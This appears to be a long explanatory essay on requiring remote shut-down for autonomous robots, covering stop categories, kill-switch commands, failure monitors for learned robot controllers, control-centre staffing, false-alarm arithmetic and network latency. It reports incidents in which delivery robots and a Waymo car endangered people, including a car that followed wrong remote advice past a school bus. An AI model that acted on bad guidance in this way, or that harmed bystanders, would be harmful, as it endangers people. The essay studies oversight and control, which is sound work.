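# Requiring Remote Shut-Down for Autonomous Robots

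## What remote shut-down means for a robot

Remote shut-down means halting a robot from a distance, with a command sent over a radio link or a data network instead of through a button on the machine. The subject has grown as more robots work among people without an attendant, such as delivery robots on pavements, carts in warehouses, humanoids, driverless cars and civilian drones. Companies run these machines in fleets and watch them on screens. The popular name for the function, "kill switch", is a poor one because people use it for at least four different commands. A law that simply required a kill switch would leave robot makers guessing which command to build.

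On the morning of 22 September 2023, a food delivery robot at Arizona State University in Tempe abruptly changed direction and knocked down a university parking attendant. It began to drive away, then reversed toward her while she was still on the ground, according to the police report on which 404 Media based *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize*. The attending officer, Van Buhler (2023), classed the incident as "No Crime" in *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident*. The woman later sued the robot's maker, Starship Technologies, for strict product liability and negligence, FOX 10 Phoenix (2026) reported. She alleges that the robot reversed without warning and left her with permanent injuries.

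Suppose the robot had continued along the path and hit a second pedestrian and then a third, and the only person able to command it was in another city, watching through its camera. That person is the supervisor, who monitors robots remotely and can send them commands. The supervisor acts for the operator, the organisation that runs the fleet and is responsible for it day to day. The manufacturer built the robot and decided in advance which commands it can obey. One company may be both manufacturer and operator. The people on the path are bystanders, who never agreed to be involved. There is also, or should be, a regulator, the public body that allows the robots on the street and can remove them.

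A supervisor can cause an accident as well as prevent one. In Chicago, in March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into bus shelters two days apart. Serve Robotics' chief executive said that three sensors on its robot had failed at once. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that a Coco Robotics vice president gave two causes for its robot's crash: muted light had made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator had decided to steer through the shelter. (The industry often calls the supervisor a "remote operator", which can be confused with the company that runs the fleet.) CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter* reports that after the Serve crash a city alderman, Walter Burnett, pressed for "consistent monitoring" of the robots and said he would consider the companies' safety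 record before deciding on their future in his ward. The pilot programme runs to May 2027.

In some places, a bystander may not be able to find a regulator. Upworthy's *Uber's delivery robot hit a woman on the street* reports that a delivery robot hit a woman in Philadelphia in May 2026 and, in her words, "kept coming at me". After ten phone calls, she concluded that no public authority was tracking the machines. Upworthy is a light outlet, so her account deserves some caution.

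### Stopping, and staying stopped

Factory machines have long had an emergency stop, usually a red button on or near the machine, that halts hazardous motion at once. It works only if somebody within reach sees the danger and presses it. The woman in Tempe would have struggled to find a button while lying on the ground with the robot backing toward her.

A remote stop is a command sent from a distance that brings a robot to a safe state, the condition in which the stopped robot poses the least danger to people around it. The safe state depends on the robot and its location. A delivery robot can safely stand still on a wide pavement but not on a tram line, and a drone that switches off its motors in the air can fall on people below. A command that only ends all motion is therefore not always a remote stop in this sense.

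Disablement is a different command that keeps a robot from restarting until someone with authority releases it. Remote shut-down capability is the broadest of these terms and covers the equipment, software, staff and procedures that make remote stop and disablement possible. The definition includes staff because an operator whose control room is empty at night does not have the capability during those hours, even if its robots respond instantly to every stop command.

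Remote shut-down does not replace the robot's own means of avoiding harm. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, lists human takeover alongside constraints, monitoring and recovery as mechanisms for robot safety. A remote stop is a rather blunt form of human takeover.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, numbered 0 to 2. The categories differ in when the motors lose power, if they lose it at all. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same scheme, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

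In a category 0 stop, the control system cuts power at once. Universal Robots' arms for work beside people do this when they exceed a safety limit or when the safety-related parts of their controls develop a fault. Universal Robots' *Glossary* calls this an uncontrolled stop. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* warns that inertia keeps the joints turning unless brakes engage at the moment power is cut, which is one of several reasons a sudden loss of power can be dangerous.

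In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power until they have finished braking, then lose it. ABB's industrial robots with the IRC5 controller work this way by default for protective stops. The servos bring the arm to rest and the controller removes drive power after about one second, according to the *Product manual* for that controller. An arm in a category 1 stop stays on its path, so a nearby worker can predict where it will come to rest.

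A category 2 stop is also controlled, but power stays on after the robot stops. Rainbow Robotics' arms decelerate all their joints as fast as they can and then hold still under power, a state that the company's *Stop Category* calls SOS, for safe operating stop. The arm can resume work without a restart. However, a powered machine can move again if its controls fail, so wenglor's *Stop Category*, an entry in the sensor maker's glossary, allows categories 0 and 1 for stopping in the event of danger but not category 2.

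That exclusion makes sense for an arm on a factory floor, but less so for a two-legged robot that needs its motors to stay upright. The scheme also doesn't cover who orders the stop, from how far away, or where the machine will be when it stops. A fixed arm always stops in the same place, but for a robot on a street, the location can matter more than the category of stop.

### Four commands under one name

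The mildest order that people call a kill switch tells a robot to slow down or leave an area. Starship gave such an order after an accident in Tallinn on 26 October 2026. One of its robots entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it, causing standing passengers to fall. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reported nine people injured, while the city's transport company said up to nine. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction during its investigation, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. An operator can give such an order with a geofence, a boundary on a digital map around an area that robots must leave or may not enter, and the fleet keeps working elsewhere.

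Most people probably picture remote shut-down as an order to stop in place. This is the simplest command to carry out, and often the right one for a robot that is pushing against somebody, but a stationary robot is an obstacle. The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025) reports that in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025, a delivery robot repeatedly swerved into the path of a man with cerebral palsy on a mobility scooter, then braked suddenly, and the two collided. Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) quotes Serve Robotics' defence that the robot "came to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of way". The company cited the stop as proof of good behaviour, though the man experienced it as the hazard. Neither account mentions a supervisor's command, but a remote order to halt at that moment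 would have put the robot in the same spot.

The obvious remedy is to order the robot to a safe place and have it stop there. This requires much more of the robot, which must still be able to see, steer and identify a safe place, and those may be the abilities that have just failed. It can also lead to disputes afterwards. In the Tallinn case, Starship said its telemetry showed that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Tallinn's transport company alleged that the robot had left the scene before the police arrived, though both accounts may refer to the same few metres of travel.

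Finally, disablement controls whether a robot can restart, and the robot need not be moving when it is disabled. Since 2015, California has required smartphones to have a function that lets the owner of a stolen phone make it unusable remotely and later restore it. Robots need an equivalent because an ordinary stop does not settle who may restart them. After a category 0 or category 1 stop, a Rainbow Robotics arm needs a restart once the danger is gone, but the stop category does not determine who may judge that it is gone. If a robot has knocked three people down, the operator would presumably not want to leave that judgement to the first employee who reaches it.

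### Who can stop it and who may

The means to stop a robot and the right to use them can belong to different people. During an armed police operation in Arizona, officers told a delivery robot to leave the area. It stayed until the operation ended, and the police had to change their plan for entering a house and making an arrest. A company truck then collected the robot. According to *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*, in which the Romanian agency Mediafax relayed an account from the American site Futurism, the robot's owners said that it had behaved as designed by stopping and waiting safely. The police wanted it to leave instead, and although they plainly had authority over the street, they had no way to give the robot an order it could act on.

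Someone may also have the means to stop a robot but not the permission. A supervisor may have a stop button on the screen and instructions not to press it without a manager's approval, so the time spent finding the manager counts as part of the stopping time. A manufacturer may still be able to halt robots it sold years ago, even though the operator who bought them never agreed to that. Any account of who can shut a robot down therefore has to cover both who has the equipment to do it and who has permission.

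### A command that arrives, a signal that fails to arrive

Engineers can build a remote stop in either of two ways. One is to use a stop command, which a supervisor sends over the network by pressing a button. The robot checks that the message is genuine and then begins to stop. Until it receives a command, it keeps operating, so a robot that has driven into a spot without reception will not stop when the supervisor presses the button.

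A heartbeat is a signal sent to a robot at fixed intervals, so that losing contact stops the robot instead of leaving it running. Each signal resets a timer on the robot, and if the timer runs out, the robot stops without waiting for a command. How long to set the timer depends on how far the robot may safely travel without receiving a signal. Older machines work on the same principle. A lawnmower cuts its engine when the user lets go of the handle. An emergency stop button in a factory sits in a circuit that carries current all the time, so a broken wire halts the machine instead of disabling the button.

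Robots that stop when they lose a heartbeat signal make more false stops, meaning stops when nothing dangerous is happening. Such a robot halts in every tunnel with poor reception, and a crash of the operator's server could halt every robot that relies on it.

A heartbeat confirms only that the link works, not that the robot is operating safely. A robot can keep driving into pedestrians while its heartbeat signals arrive on time, until someone deliberately sends a stop command or withholds the heartbeat. Stop commands and heartbeats guard against different failures, and a robot that works among people has good reason to have both.

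### The European Parliament's kill switch

Politicians have been interested in the idea since at least January 2017, when the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee backed a report by Luxembourg MEP Mady Delvaux. The news report *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) presented kill switches as an example of the urgent rules that members wanted. The committee's press release, reproduced in FIAMC's *Robots*, proposed only that a voluntary code of conduct recommend that designers include such switches, so that people could turn robots off in emergencies.

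The full Parliament adopted the resolution by a large majority on 16 February 2017, though sources differ on the exact count. The European Parliament's press release (2017) reports 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, as do EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in its own Legislative Observatory, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The first count is safer to use because more sources support it.

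That majority approved only one line on the subject, in an annex. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) includes a model "Licence for designers", which tells designers to integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". The line does not mention the emergencies described in the press release. It also does not specify whether the switch is a button on the robot or a remote command, who may use it, how fast it must work, or what condition it should leave the robot in. "Opt-out" might even suggest a way for users to be left alone rather than a way to stop a robot that is running over a pedestrian. The engineers' code of conduct, which the Parliament expressly made voluntary, has no kill-switch provision.

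Paragraph 3 in the body of the resolution calls it essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines "at all times". This demand is far stronger than the line in the annex, but it includes no more detail about how to meet it. The vote did not make law. Only the European Commission could propose legislation, and it could decline if it gave its reasons. Binding rules on stopping machines come mainly from machinery and vehicle law.

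### From noticing to restarting

The Parliament's line describes the switch as a component that a designer fits, but the imagined supervisor in another city needs more than a switch. Somebody, or some piece of software, must first notice that the robot is hitting people. Serve Robotics said that its team in Chicago went to clean up "as soon as we learned about the incident", which doesn't specify how long that took. The operator must also have already chosen a trigger, the observed condition that justifies a stop. Otherwise, the supervisor will have to work out a policy while watching a collision.

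Someone must then decide which of the four commands to give, and whether to send it to one robot or all of them. The command has to reach the robot in time and come from someone entitled to send it. The robot has to stop without creating a new danger where it stands. Last, a person with the authority to do so must decide when it may move again. These are the five links of the chain: notice, decide, transmit, stop, restart. If any of the first three fails, the robot keeps driving. A bad stop can itself injure someone, and a careless restart returns the robot to the pavement with the same fault.

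## Noticing unsafe behaviour across a fleet

Before a robot can be programmed to stop when it "behaves unacceptably", someone must turn that judgement into a trigger that software or a supervisor can check. A usable trigger specifies something the robot or the control centre can measure, a limit, and how long the robot may exceed that limit before it has to stop. For example, the trigger could be "faster than 6 km/h on a pavement for more than half a second" rather than "driving dangerously".

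### Triggers a machine can test

Hard limits on speed, contact force and location are the easiest triggers to write because software only has to compare one number with another, which it can do many times a second without understanding the scene. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) works out such rules for a depot where delivery vans drive themselves between parking, washing and charging bays. It grades each safety function on the car industry's scale of integrity levels, which rises from A to D. For a depot where people walk freely and vans travel at up to 25 mph, the limit on speed and acceleration received a C, the highest grade any function received.

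The vans must stop if they lose contact with the depot's computers for more than 3 seconds, a precise limit that is based on a miscalculation. Pandey and colleagues justify it by calculating that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own sensors. It actually covers about 20 metres, so a van that lost contact could travel twice its sensing range before the rule stopped it. A regulator who adopted the 3-second limit for the same reason would repeat this error.

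A second kind of trigger is departure from the planned path. In the depot, a central computer sets each van's path, and a van rarely needs to leave it. But a delivery robot on a pavement leaves its path whenever it goes around a dog, so its operator has to choose how far it can stray and for how long. Tight limits cause false alarms, while loose ones may let the robot reach the road.

A robot can detect a bump from a jolt or a sudden rise in motor current. One bump might be a kerb, so an operator may prefer to stop the robot after two bumps within a minute. In Tempe, the robot knocked down the parking attendant and then reversed toward her. The two-bump rule would have allowed the first blow and possibly a second. Stopping after any contact above a certain force would have protected her better, but the robot would also stop whenever it hit a kerb hard.

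Robots can also test themselves. A depot van stops if it loses its brakes or its power supply. A similar rule could stop a delivery robot when too few of its sensors respond, and it might have helped in Chicago, where Serve Robotics blamed its crash on three sensors failing at once. However, the rule would detect only sensors that stop responding or report a fault, so it would miss a camera that still sends pictures through a muddy lens.

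Bystanders notice things that the robot's instruments don't measure. Bot Auto, a driverless truck company operating in Texas, has remote staff who can help shut down a truck at a police officer's direction, according to The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*. An operator can set a rule for bystanders' reports that is as definite as a speed limit, such as stopping a robot after any call about an injury until a supervisor has looked at the scene. This works only if the caller can reach the operator and identify the robot. The woman hit in Philadelphia made ten calls without finding any authority that tracked the robots.

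### Misbehaviour that fits no limit

In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, Domonoske (2026) told listeners of the American broadcaster NPR that driverless cars avoid common human errors such as speeding and distraction, but can make "weirder mistakes". For example, a ride she ordered in Los Angeles caused trouble for some construction workers. Checking only whether cars obey the speed limit would not detect a car that is in the wrong place at a lawful speed.

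Perception errors are particularly hard to catch because the robot checks its behaviour against its own sensor data. If it fails to detect a glass wall, it may plan a path through the wall and follow that path exactly. It stays within the speed limit and its self-checks find no fault, so the first trigger to go off is the one for contact, after the robot has hit the glass.

Other behaviour is unacceptable only in certain settings or sequences. Swerving or braking suddenly can be sensible, but a robot in West Hollywood that did both in front of a man on a mobility scooter became a hazard. Standing in a doorway for ten seconds is harmless unless the building is on fire. A programmer could write a rule for the doorway, but would then need rules for stairwells, ambulances, funeral processions and so on.

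Learned controllers make unsafe behaviour even harder to notice. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Nobody wrote rules for its behaviour, so researchers have none to check it against. They look instead for signs that the controller is failing, and they have found that one sign is not enough.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proposes a monitor called Sentinel, which combines two detectors. One looks for erratic behaviour by measuring how the controller's choice of actions changes over time. The other uses a model that can interpret images to judge whether the robot is making progress, because a robot can move smoothly without advancing its task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) similarly reports that one of its two signals did well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements, and the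 other when it retried the same action endlessly. Using both detectors covers more failures, but may also cause more false alarms if either can raise the alarm alone.

### What detection experiments have achieved

A detector is most useful for a remote stop if it raises the alarm before harm occurs. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor called MIND that reads activity inside the controller. A second neural network separates this activity into features, and a fixed rule matches some of them to facts such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper is about to close". The monitor learns from recorded successes and failures how the features behave before a failure. It raises an alarm when its score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row, so a single noisy frame does not trigger it.

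Ahmed and colleagues tested MIND on three controllers in simulation and on one of them, π0.5, in a physical robot. They scored detection on a scale where 1 means every failed attempt was rated more alarming than every successful one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For π0.5, detection scored 0.991 using the named features and 0.988 using the controller's raw activity, but the raw activity gave twice as many false alarms. These scores do not measure how early an alarm comes.

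With two seconds' warning, for example, software might stop a slow arm, but a supervisor would struggle to hear the alarm, look at the scene and decide what to do in time. MIND can shorten the decision because it reports which features contributed most to the alarm. A supervisor could learn that the gripper was about to close too early, instead of guessing whether the robot had misjudged the position of the bowl.

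Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, checked whether alarms came in time. They marked the moment in each failed attempt when the robot made an obvious mistake or stalled so badly that someone needed to intervene, and counted an alarm as early only if it came no later than that moment. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed attempt before the failure. They argued that training on what follows teaches a detector to recognise robots that have already failed. On unseen tasks, VLA-TuG's early-detection score was up to 30% better than the score of the strongest other learned detector.

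Their other contribution concerns guarantees. Earlier methods typically put a limit on false alarms but promised nothing about missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues let the user choose a maximum false-alarm rate, α, and a minimum rate of early detection, β. They then use recorded attempts to find an alarm threshold that meets both targets with a chosen probability, 1 − δ:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

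Both targets held in every run for which the method could certify a threshold, compared with 57–71% of runs for rival methods. When the robot faced tasks not included in the calibration, the false-alarm target held in only 40–86% of certified runs, against 0–21% for the rivals. So if such a detector is used on streets, a false-alarm rate measured in one neighbourhood may not hold in the next. Both teams tested robots that handle objects, so their results are limited evidence of how well a detector would protect pedestrians.

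### From the robot to the control room

Monitoring begins on the robot, because onboard checks don't have to wait for a network. In the depot that Pandey and colleagues describe, each van brakes by itself if it detects an obstacle within its stopping distance. It also sends the control centre its position, speed, driving mode, warnings and sensor data. Supervisors can only examine what the robot sends, so the operator has to decide in advance what that will include.

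The depot's computers then compare the van's data with their own. Cameras and laser scanners cover the whole floor and track every vehicle and pedestrian, so they could detect a person the van missed. A delivery company has no such cameras along a city's pavements, so its control centre relies mostly on the robot's sensors. An error in the robot's perception can therefore appear on the control centre's screen without anyone noticing.

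If a van leaves its planned path, the dashboard shows or sounds an alarm. The person at the dashboard can see every van's planned path and the state of every sensor, and can send an emergency stop to any van. Pandey and colleagues analysed the design of a prototype, so they have no figures on how often the alarm goes off or how quickly people respond.

A control centre can also compare robots with one another. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots normally has two hard bumps per 1,000 hours of driving, and the operator sends a software update to 200 of them. Over the next ten-hour day, those 200 robots drive a total of 2,000 hours and should have about four bumps. Instead, 15 of them have one bump each. A supervisor who looked at any one of these robots would see only a single bump, which is unremarkable. But if bumps are independent, chance alone would produce 15 or more across the updated group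 only about once in 50,000 such days. If the other 800 robots still have their usual 16 or so, the update is the most likely cause.

To make this comparison, the operator must know which software each robot was running at the time. Gao and colleagues require every robot to identify its active configuration, and records of its work to identify the version that produced them, since several versions can be in use at once. The operator must also compare robots that work in similar conditions. If all 200 updated robots work in a city where it snowed that day, the operator should compare them with robots in the same city that still run the old version. An operator who updates the whole fleet overnight can compare the robots only with their own past behaviour.

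Fleet comparison is slow because a pattern appears only after several incidents. It cannot protect the first person hit, though it may prevent later incidents. It also gives the operator a reason to consider stopping robots that haven't yet done anything wrong, which a monitor on a single robot cannot do.

### Who watches one robot and who watches them all

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) divides the human work between two roles. A supervisor, called the remote operator in the paper, deals with one vehicle at a time. The supervisor studies the video, vehicle data and map, and can advise the vehicle, drive it remotely where the law permits, or stop it safely. A fleet manager watches many vehicles or the entire fleet for anything abnormal, handles delays and emergency calls, and passes driving problems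 to a supervisor.

To explain this division of roles, Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, because understanding what is happening with either takes too much mental effort. In a small fleet, the same person may hold both roles, but a fleet manager who takes over a vehicle becomes its supervisor, and someone else should then watch the rest of the fleet.

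The framework is less clear about who should order a stop. In principle the fleet manager makes no safety-critical decisions, but Wolf and colleagues allow that the fleet manager could order a halt, since the command takes only a moment. They doubt whether someone watching the whole fleet would know enough about a single vehicle's surroundings. That doubt seems a weak reason to wait for a supervisor when a delivery robot is on a wide pavement, but a much stronger one when a car is in a tunnel. The framework is based on a literature review and regular expert meetings, so it shows how a control centre might divide the work but doesn't measure whether that division leads to faster or better stops.

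Companies reveal little about how they staff such centres. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American driverless vehicle companies about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their answers, records that all seven refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. Markey accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" and urged federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

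According to the answers, many of these staff wait for the vehicle to request help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists answer requests from the trucks and cannot drive them. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. At Tesla, remote staff watch a queue of requests and connect to a vehicle only when the company's software assigns them to it.

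Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gave the most useful numbers. On 17 February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026). That is one agent for roughly 43 cars, or somewhat fewer if some cars were parked or charging. Waymo withheld the official ratio as confidential in its letter to Markey. About half the agents work in the Philippines, and only a specialised team in the United States responds to collisions, so fewer than 70 people are available for the worst cases.

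When a car needs help, it sends a question, and an available agent answers it and returns to the pool. The letter states that agents do not passively monitor cars to see when they need help. On average, an answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the network delay. Alerts of a possible collision should reach staff in about 100 milliseconds. A car that detects a collision should pull over whether or not anyone confirms it.

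These are good response times for a car that has detected its own problem. They don't measure how long Waymo would take to notice a car that was misbehaving without detecting it, which is when a remote stop matters most. Bot Auto says its remote staff actively monitor operations, which might shorten the delay, but The Trucker gives no staffing ratio or response time.

Human judgement can also make matters worse. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The school bus case supports him, since neither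 the agent nor the car caught the mistake.

### Sixty false alarms a day

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots runs ten hours a day and has one dangerous deviation a day. A monitor checks each robot every minute, catches 95% of dangerous deviations, and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 checks.

The monitor makes 1,000 × 10 × 60 = 600,000 checks a day. Nearly all are of robots that are behaving well, and one in 10,000 of those checks produces a false alarm, or about 60 a day. The real deviation produces 0.95 alarms a day on average, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.95 ÷ 60.95, or 1.6%.

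| Fleet and monitor | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 | 0.95 | 1.6% |
| Monitor catches every deviation | 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Monitor errs ten times less often | 6 | 0.95 | 14% |
| One deviation every ten days | 60 | 0.095 | 0.16% |

Reducing errors changes the share far more than catching the last 5% of deviations, which barely affects it. The bottom row is rather discouraging because alarms become less believable as robots become safer. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a bound on this share for their detector, since a user can't judge whether to believe an alarm from a low false-alarm rate alone.

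Their experiments count false alarms per successful attempt at a task, so their error rates are not directly comparable with rates counted per check. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of successful attempts would raise up to 100 false alarms a day across 1,000 robots that each made ten attempts a day.

If the operator lets the monitor stop robots automatically, the fleet makes 60 false stops a day, and each robot stops needlessly about once every 17 days. When a delivery robot stops on a wide pavement, someone's lunch arrives late, and 60 such delays a day seem acceptable if the monitor also halts a robot that is running people over. For robotaxis on fast roads, 60 needless stops a day could cause more harm than the one deviation the monitor prevents. *RESCUE* (2026) similarly argues that, for learned controllers, predicting failure is not enough and a monitor's value depends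 on whether the intervention improves the outcome. An operator could let the monitor slow the robot at once and leave the full stop to a supervisor.

The supervisor then faces about six alarms an hour. At two minutes each, checking them takes around two hours of a ten-hour day, which is manageable. But a supervisor who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 98% of the time. If six supervisors share the work, each sees about ten alarms a day and a real one roughly once a week. They would probably pay less attention to the fiftieth false alarm than to the first.

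Fatigue makes this worse, and companies manage it differently. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla uses software to detect inattention, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, may reduce the number of cars available when its remote staff are too busy. In their letters to Markey, none of these companies showed how response speed or accuracy changes over a shift.

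False alarms can also use up other people's time. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger in Los Angeles who dozed off on the way home from a birthday party and woke to find firefighters opening the car door and asking if he was all right.

One remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. If the monitor's errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 60 a day to about one every five months. But they probably aren't, because a shadow that causes a false alarm at noon may well cause another at 12:01. Waiting for the second check also takes another minute, during which a robot moving at 6 km/h travels 100 metres. Checking every second would shorten the wait, but with the same error rate per check, a single-alarm rule would then produce 3,600 false alarms a day. A better second check uses different evidence, such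 as a camera image to confirm a jolt, so that it is less likely to repeat the first check's error.

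## Getting the stop command to the robot in time

Even when an alarm is real and the supervisor believes it, the robot keeps moving until a command arrives and the brakes do their work. The time from hazard to standstill has five parts: detection, human decision, transmission, processing on board and braking. During the first four, the robot travels at its normal speed, v. It then slows at a rate a, so the total distance is:

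distance = v × (detection + decision + transmission + processing) + v² ÷ 2a

A robot that goes twice as fast therefore travels twice as far before braking begins, and needs four times the distance to brake.

### Where the delay comes from

The best recent measurements come from remote driving, in which a person steers a vehicle by video. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, parked a test car in Luxembourg and turned a steering wheel in a nearby building. Gyroscopes recorded when each steering wheel began to move, and a light sensor on the remote screen recorded when an LED in front of the car's camera became visible. Over a commercial 5G network, the picture took 193 milliseconds on average to reach the screen and the command took 306 milliseconds to move the car's steering wheel, a total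 of about half a second.

The network accounted for about 25 of those 499 milliseconds. Provost and colleagues attribute roughly 270 to the car's steering controller and mechanism and 120 to the camera, though they estimated both by subtracting what they could measure from the total. Switching from 5G to 4G raised the median delay from 498 to 516 milliseconds. An operator who wants faster stops would probably gain more from a quicker actuator than from a newer network.

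Other tests also found short network delays. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 47 milliseconds for a signal to cross the network and return, and 202 milliseconds for an image to get from camera to screen. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reported typical delays in Modena of 18–20 milliseconds over 5G and 2–3 milliseconds over short-range radio to roadside units.

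These figures may not apply to delivery robots, because the Luxembourg car was standing still and its steering may respond faster or slower than a robot's brakes. They also depend on how the delay is measured. In an earlier test, the same team got a median of almost 800 milliseconds for the command alone, because a magnet on the steering wheel had to pass a sensor before the clock stopped. A legal limit on stopping time therefore has to define when the clock starts and stops.

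Remote driving also needs shorter delays than a remote stop does. A driver corrects the steering continuously and has to see the result of each correction, whereas a supervisor stopping a robot sends one command. A robot moving at walking pace travels less than a metre during a half-second delay.

### How far the robot travels

A delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, and braking at 1.5 m/s² needs one second and 0.75 m to stop. If it loses its heartbeat signal and its timer runs for 0.3 seconds before braking begins, it travels another 0.45 m. The robot therefore stops 1.2 m after losing the signal, without anyone having to decide to stop it.

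If a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice the problem and press the button, the robot travels another 15 m. The table combines this assumed reaction time with delays like those in Luxembourg.

| Part of the stop | Time | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the supervisor | 0.2 s | 0.3 m |
| Supervisor notices and decides | 10 s | 15 m |
| Command crosses the network | 0.01 s | 0.015 m |
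| Robot processes the command and its brakes respond | 0.3 s | 0.45 m |
| Robot brakes | 1 s | 0.75 m |
| Total | 11.5 s | 16.5 m |

A supervisor may take longer than ten seconds to act. If they spent two minutes checking the alarm before stopping the robot, it would travel 180 m. It makes more sense to stop a pavement robot first and check the alarm afterwards, at least where a needless stop does little harm.

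A pedestrian who steps out two metres ahead of this robot has a little over a second before it reaches them. No supervisor can help in that time, so the robot must detect the person and brake by itself, as the depot vans do in the design by Pandey and colleagues. Remote stop is mainly useful for limiting harm that lasts or recurs. In Tempe, a remote command probably could not have stopped the robot from hitting the parking attendant the first time, but if someone had been watching, it might have kept the robot from reversing toward her.

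If an alarm sounds two seconds before a collision, this robot has 3 m in which to stop. An automatic stop takes 1.2 m, but a stop by the supervisor in the table takes more than 3 m.

### How many missed heartbeats to allow

A short heartbeat timeout reduces the distance a robot travels after losing contact, but it also causes more false stops. Suppose the operator sends ten signals a second, and each signal independently has a 1% chance of being lost. If the robot stops after three misses in a row, the chance of losing any three consecutive signals is 0.01³, or one in a million. Each robot is sent 36,000 signals an hour, so a fleet of 1,000 would make about 36 false stops an hour.

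| Robot stops after | Travel before braking | False stops across 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 3 misses | 0.45 m | 36 an hour |
| 4 misses | 0.60 m | one every 2.8 hours |
| 5 misses | 0.75 m | one every 280 hours |

Waiting for five misses seems worthwhile, because the robot travels 0.3 m farther and the false stops almost disappear. Five misses at this rate also equal half a second. Guidance from FME (2024), the Dutch technology industry's federation, allows a wireless control to be interrupted for at most that long before the machine must stop automatically, and FME asks for a risk analysis to justify even half a second.

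However, the calculation assumes that losses are independent, and real losses come in bursts. The robot moves only 15 cm between heartbeats, so if a building blocks one signal, it will almost certainly block the next one too. Congestion on a mobile network also lasts longer than the tenth of a second between heartbeats.

If the robot instead loses the same 1% of its signals all at once, during 36 seconds under a bridge each hour, it will stop there whether the limit is three misses, five or a hundred. The fleet makes 1,000 false stops an hour at any of these limits. To choose a sensible timeout, an operator needs to know how long the gaps last and where they occur, as well as the average loss rate.

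Measurements in Modena show that packet losses cluster in certain places. Cauchi and colleagues drove a car around the city at about 30 km/h while it sent video over 5G and roadside radio at the same time. On most of the route, nearly all the 5G packets arrived, but in narrow streets between tall buildings and at complicated junctions, the share often fell to about 90%. They attribute the drop to competition for the network and to buildings blocking the signal. Even if losses at that rate were independent, a robot with a three-miss limit would stop more than 30 times an hour. However, the test measured video sent from the car, and a heartbeat travels to the robot, so an operator would have to measure its own link.

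### Dead zones and crowded networks

In Modena, reception from the roadside units was almost perfect along the streets they covered and then ended abruptly, while 5G was available along the whole route except for occasional gaps, though it was weak in places. Cauchi and colleagues recommend using both, with 5G as the general connection and roadside radio at the most dangerous junctions. A delivery company could similarly use two mobile networks, but the second adds little protection if both use the same mast or if the robot is in a tunnel.

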